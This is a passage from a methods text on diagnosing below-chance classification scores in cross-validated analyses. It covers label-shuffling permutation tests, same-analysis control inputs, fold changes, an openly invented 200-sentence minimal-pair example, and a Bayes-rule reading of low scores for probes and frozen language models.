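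Each shuffle has to go through the whole cross-validation. In simulations, *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found that this was the only valid way to run the test. Some researchers shuffle the whole dataset before cross-validation, and others shuffle each fold separately. *MVPA permutation schemes* (2013) compares the two and reports that they often give different null distributions.

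Any choice that depends on the scores should be repeated after each shuffle. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and reported the best of 29 layers, which had an AUROC of 0.938. After each shuffle, Vicidomini searched all the layers again and kept the best score. These best scores averaged 0.588, even though the shuffled labels were meaningless. An evaluator who reports the *worst* layer should likewise keep the worst score from each shuffle.

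*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows the same selection effect in probes trained to predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. With shuffled labels, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers but about 0.56 at the best layer for each model and writing style.

Thousands of repetitions can be slow, but there is a shortcut for probes fitted by linear regression. *Excess Separability* (2026) calculates once how each layer's predictions depend on the training labels, then applies the result to every shuffle. It estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression.

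### Where the shuffled scores are centred

The p-value shows whether a score is unusual for this analysis, and the average of the shuffled scores can show why the score is low.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the features but keeps the number of items in each class. If fixed class counts cause the low score, the shuffled scores will also be low. Kohavi's majority rule would score 0% after every shuffle of a balanced dataset. The logistic regression that Austin and colleagues tested on random data had an average AUROC of 0.23 under leave-one-out, so shuffled labels on similar data should give about 0.23 too.

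In that situation, the real score might have a p-value of 0.5. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) explains that a bias shared by all the shuffles does not invalidate a permutation test. But an evaluator who looked only at the p-value would conclude that nothing was wrong, so evaluators also need to check the average score across the shuffles.

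*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) studied how language models turn written theories into programs. In one of its four sets of shuffled controls, the AUROC averaged 0.436, with a standard deviation of 0.063. A single shuffled score that low would be unremarkable, but an average that low over many shuffles suggests a bias in the analysis. The study subtracts the shuffled average from the real score, so a real AUROC of exactly 0.5 would count as an improvement of 0.064. Fixed totals could explain the low average, but the study does not establish the cause.

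Shuffling the labels can also create the below-chance bias it is meant to detect. If the real folds have exactly equal class counts and the evaluator shuffles the labels without moving items between folds, most folds will become unbalanced. The shuffled scores may then fall below chance even though the real analysis has no such bias. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues follow the usual practice of dividing the data into new folds after every shuffle. The new folds need to be stratified in the same way as the real ones.

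If the shuffled scores average 50% and the real score is far below that, class counts don't explain the low score. Two readers who commented on Etzel's post about *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* reported different patterns. One found many brain regions with accuracies around 40–45%, and the shuffled scores were similarly low. The other was decoding which of two sounds a subject had heard, and got about 30% with the real labels but 50% after shuffling. Etzel told the second reader that something was probably mislabelled or had gone wrong in processing, and recommended checking whether the classifier could tell sound from silence, then whether each fold had equal numbers of both sounds.

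The arrangement of the items could also be the cause, because a full shuffle of the labels destroys it. In a large set of minimal pairs, the shuffle leaves about half of the pairs with matching labels, so a classifier that copies the partner's label scores about 50%. To keep the arrangement, the evaluator can instead randomly decide whether to swap the two labels within each pair. Partners still have opposite labels, so the copying classifier still scores 0%.

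Vicidomini swapped labels within pairs in this way, but also kept both sentences of each pair in the same fold, so the pairing could not lower the scores. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) used a similar method for items with four possible labels. It changed the labels of all items in a scenario by the same random rule, with a different rule for each scenario.

Restricted shuffles also give more accurate p-values when neighbouring items are alike. Schreiber and Krekelberg found that shuffling individual time points produced too many false positives, while shuffling whole blocks produced the expected 5%. Where each group belongs to a single class, such as all the trials from one person, Jamalabadi and colleagues proposed shuffling by group. According to BCCN Munich's announcement of their work, *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*, this keeps false positives at the intended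 rate.

A design can be biased without producing a significant result. In Görgen and colleagues' four-run example, six of the 16 possible orders score 0%, so a permutation test that swaps labels within runs gives the real score of 0% a p-value of 0.375.

For a frozen model, the evaluator can shuffle the answer key and rescore the stored replies without running the model again. Unreadable replies count as wrong under any key, so they lower the shuffled scores too. If a yes-or-no key and the model's answers are both lopsided, the shuffled scores average out to the correct chance level for those answers. If the key is off by one letter or the questions are misleading, the shuffled scores are at the usual chance level and the real score is below it.

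### Replacing the inputs

A same-analysis test keeps the labels and the pipeline but replaces each item's features with another variable. Görgen and colleagues ran such tests on their four-run example. Using the condition label as the feature gave 100% accuracy, as expected. The run number gave 50%, random numbers averaged about 50%, and the trial's position within the run gave 0%. The 0% result identifies trial order as a possible cause of below-chance scores, and researchers can run this test before collecting any brain scans.

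Reaction times that depended only on trial order also gave 0%. Researchers often check reaction times with a t-test instead, which would have found no difference here. The check has to use cross-validation because that is where the problem arises.

Running an analysis on random numbers can expose faults that no design variable would explain. Görgen and colleagues also tried to decode which of two buttons people had pressed. Each run had 12 presses of one button and three of the other, and the pipeline averaged the presses of each button before classification. It found information about the button all over the brain less than two seconds after the press, which looked impossible. When the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers, the test for above-chance accuracy was significant in 33% of the simulations instead of the expected 5%. An average of three measurements varies more than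 an average of 12, and the classifier could use this difference to tell the buttons apart. With equal numbers of presses, the rate fell to 5.4%.

A benchmark harness that trains a classifier can run the same tests.

- **The correct label as the only feature.** The score should be 100%. A lower score suggests a fault in the code, such as labels in the wrong order. This test cannot detect a wrong answer key, because the input and the key contain the same errors.
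- **Item number, template, text length or pair identity.** None of these should predict the label. If one of them scores well below chance, it may explain the real score.
- **Random numbers.** Over many repetitions, the average shows what this classifier scores under this split when it has no information.
- **The training set's majority label, and the negative of its mean label.** These predictors ignore the items. If their scores differ from chance, the split leaks class counts.

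Templates and pairs are categories, so the evaluator should give each one its own yes-or-no feature. If the evaluator numbered the templates from 1 to 50 instead, a linear classifier would treat template 50 as more similar to template 49 than to template 1.

In language models, the embedding layer can serve as another control. Vicidomini's true and false sentences differed in one word and both ended in a full stop. At this layer, before the model has processed any context, the full stop has the same activations in both sentences, so a correct analysis must give an AUROC of 0.5, as Vicidomini's did. Without the full stop, the sentences ended in different words, and the AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models.

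Running many such tests makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 64%. Görgen and colleagues suggest keeping the usual threshold for a few important tests and using a stricter one for the rest. They also suggest checking whether the results vary together. If a test using the template alone scores lowest on the same tasks where the real classifier does, the template is a more likely cause. They warn that their approach cannot detect every problem and doesn't fix the ones it finds.

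### Changing the split

A failed test shows that a factor *could* lower the score. To find out whether it did, the evaluator can remove that factor and score the same items again.

If class counts may be the cause, the evaluator should use exact stratification or rebalanced leave-one-out. Stratified and unstratified folds should be compared at the same size, because changing the number of folds also changes how much data each classifier trains on. For related items, the evaluator should keep each pair, template or source in one fold. If the designers matched the classes on a feature, every test fold should preserve the match.

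For few-shot examples, the cleanest comparison is to draw the same number of examples from a separate pool. Running the model without examples also removes the dependence, but the score could then fall for another reason, such as the model answering in a format the harness doesn't accept.

The table shows what each cause should do. "Near chance" allows for the small shifts that come from sampling without replacement.

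| Cause | Average after shuffling all labels | Most informative check | What should raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class counts | Below chance | Random numbers score below chance | Exact stratification or rebalancing |
| Classes matched on a feature | Near chance | The feature alone scores below chance | Folds that preserve the match |
| Opposite-label pairs in different folds | Near chance | Swapping labels within pairs keeps scores low | Keeping pairs together |
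| Confound regression on the whole dataset | Near chance | Random features with the real labels and confound score below chance | Regression within each training set |
| Few-shot examples from the test set | Slightly below chance | Copying the examples' majority label scores below chance | A separate pool of examples |
| A feature that reverses in a new dataset | Near chance | The probe does well on held-out items from its own dataset | Training on both kinds of data |
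| Unreadable replies | Below chance | Many items have no extracted answer | Better prompts or answer extraction |
| Systematically wrong key | Near chance | Someone who knows the subject checks the answers | A corrected key |
| Misleading questions | Near chance | Different models choose the same wrong option | A better model |
| Bad luck | Near chance | The real score lies within the shuffled scores | New items |

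Causes can occur together, and some can offset each other, as in the earlier example where duplicates and pairs combined to give exactly 50%. The average after shuffling is also useless if the evaluator has too few items. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), shuffled AUROCs for telling two forms of dementia apart had a standard deviation of 0.106 around an average of 0.517, so a real AUROC of 0.35 would not have stood out.

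A new split would not change a reversal on negated statements. Vicidomini kept the test facts out of the training data, yet a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative test statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

### A case with 200 sentences

The following example is invented, but its results are consistent with each other. An evaluator has 200 sentences in 100 minimal pairs and uses a nearest-neighbour classifier on a language model's activations to tell the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, the classifier gets 82 sentences right, or 41%.

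The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.7% for 82 or fewer right answers out of 200. Since the score is cross-validated, the evaluator also shuffles all the labels and repeats the analysis. The shuffled scores average 49.7%, because each sentence shares its label with 99 of the other 199. This average is close to 50%, so class counts are an unlikely cause of the low score. The shuffled scores vary more than coin tosses do, because when two sentences are each other's nearest neighbours, the classifier gets both right or both wrong. The p-value from the shuffles is somewhere between 2% and 5%, so the score is suspicious but could be bad luck.

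The evaluator then swaps labels only within pairs, and the average score falls to 25%. The pairing is therefore enough to push this classifier far below chance. Although the real score of 41% is also below chance, it is at least three standard deviations above this average. The classifier therefore does better than it would if the activations carried no information about grammar.

Next come the same-analysis tests.

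| Input or predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 100% |
| Pair identity | 0% |
| Position in the file | 0% |
| Random numbers | 49.7% on average |
| Majority label of the training set | 0% |
| Negative of the training mean | AUROC of 1.0 |

Three of these results could mislead the evaluator. The last two rows show that the split leaks class counts, as leave-one-out always does. But the nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't use class counts, and its score on random numbers shows no sign of this problem. Position in the file gives 0% because the acceptable and unacceptable sentences alternate, so both neighbours of a sentence have the opposite label. The classifier never receives the position, and it still scores 41% on the activations when the evaluator shuffles the file.

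The remaining possible cause is the pairs. For each test sentence, the evaluator looks up the nearest training sentence, which is the test sentence's partner in 100 cases. The classifier gets none of those 100 test sentences right, compared with 82 of the other 100.

Finally, the evaluator changes the split. Rebalanced leave-one-out hardly changes the score, since the randomly dropped sentence is the partner only once in 100 folds. Holding out both sentences of a pair together raises the score to 78%. Of the 100 sentences that had been closest to their partners, 74 are now classified correctly. The answers for the other 100 sentences do not change, because those sentences' nearest neighbours are still in the training set.

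The diagnosis is shared-content dependence, and 78% is the better estimate of how well the classifier would do on new pairs. If the score had stayed near 41% with the pairs kept together, the evaluator would have had to look for another cause, such as reversed labels on some types of sentence.

### The score as a diagnostic test

Most evaluators will see the low score before they run any of these tests. To judge how strongly it should make them suspect the split, they can use the standard method doctors use to interpret a test for a disease.

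The *sensitivity* s is the share of evaluations with a non-independent split that score below chance. The *false-alarm rate* f is the share of evaluations without one that score below chance anyway, whether from noise or another cause. The *predictive value* is the share of below-chance scores that come from evaluations with a non-independent split. If a share π of all evaluations have such a split, Bayes' rule gives

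predictive value = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π)).

Nobody has measured these rates for AI benchmarks, so the inputs in the next table are assumptions. One column covers a probe cross-validated on a small dataset with a weak signal, and the other covers a frozen language model that answers questions without few-shot examples. For the frozen model, a non-independent split means contamination. Both columns assume that 30% of evaluations have a non-independent split, so any difference in predictive value comes from s and f.

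| | Small cross-validated probe | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-independent split, π (assumed) | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, s (assumed) | 20% | 0.5% |
| False-alarm rate, f (assumed) | 5% | 2% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 probes, 300 have a non-independent split. Of those 300, 60 score below chance, compared with 35 of the other 700. A below-chance score raises the probability of a non-independent split from 30% to 63%. For the frozen model, the same result lowers the probability from 30% to 10%, because contamination mostly raises scores and so makes a contaminated model less likely than a clean one to score below chance.

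The probe's predictive value depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator uses a binomial test on leave-one-out scores, a rate of 10% may be more realistic, since Noirhomme and colleagues found rates of 8–13% for high scores. The predictive value is then 46%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5% but only 10% of probes have a non-independent split, the predictive value is 31%.

A score that is not below chance is weak evidence that the split is sound. Of the 905 probes with such scores, 240 (27%) still have a non-independent split, barely less than the original 30%.

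Assume also that a second test, keeping related items together, clearly raises the score in 80% of the low-scoring probes with a non-independent split and in 5% of those without one. Of the 60 affected probes, 48 would show this increase, compared with about two of the other 35, and the predictive value would rise from 63% to 96%.
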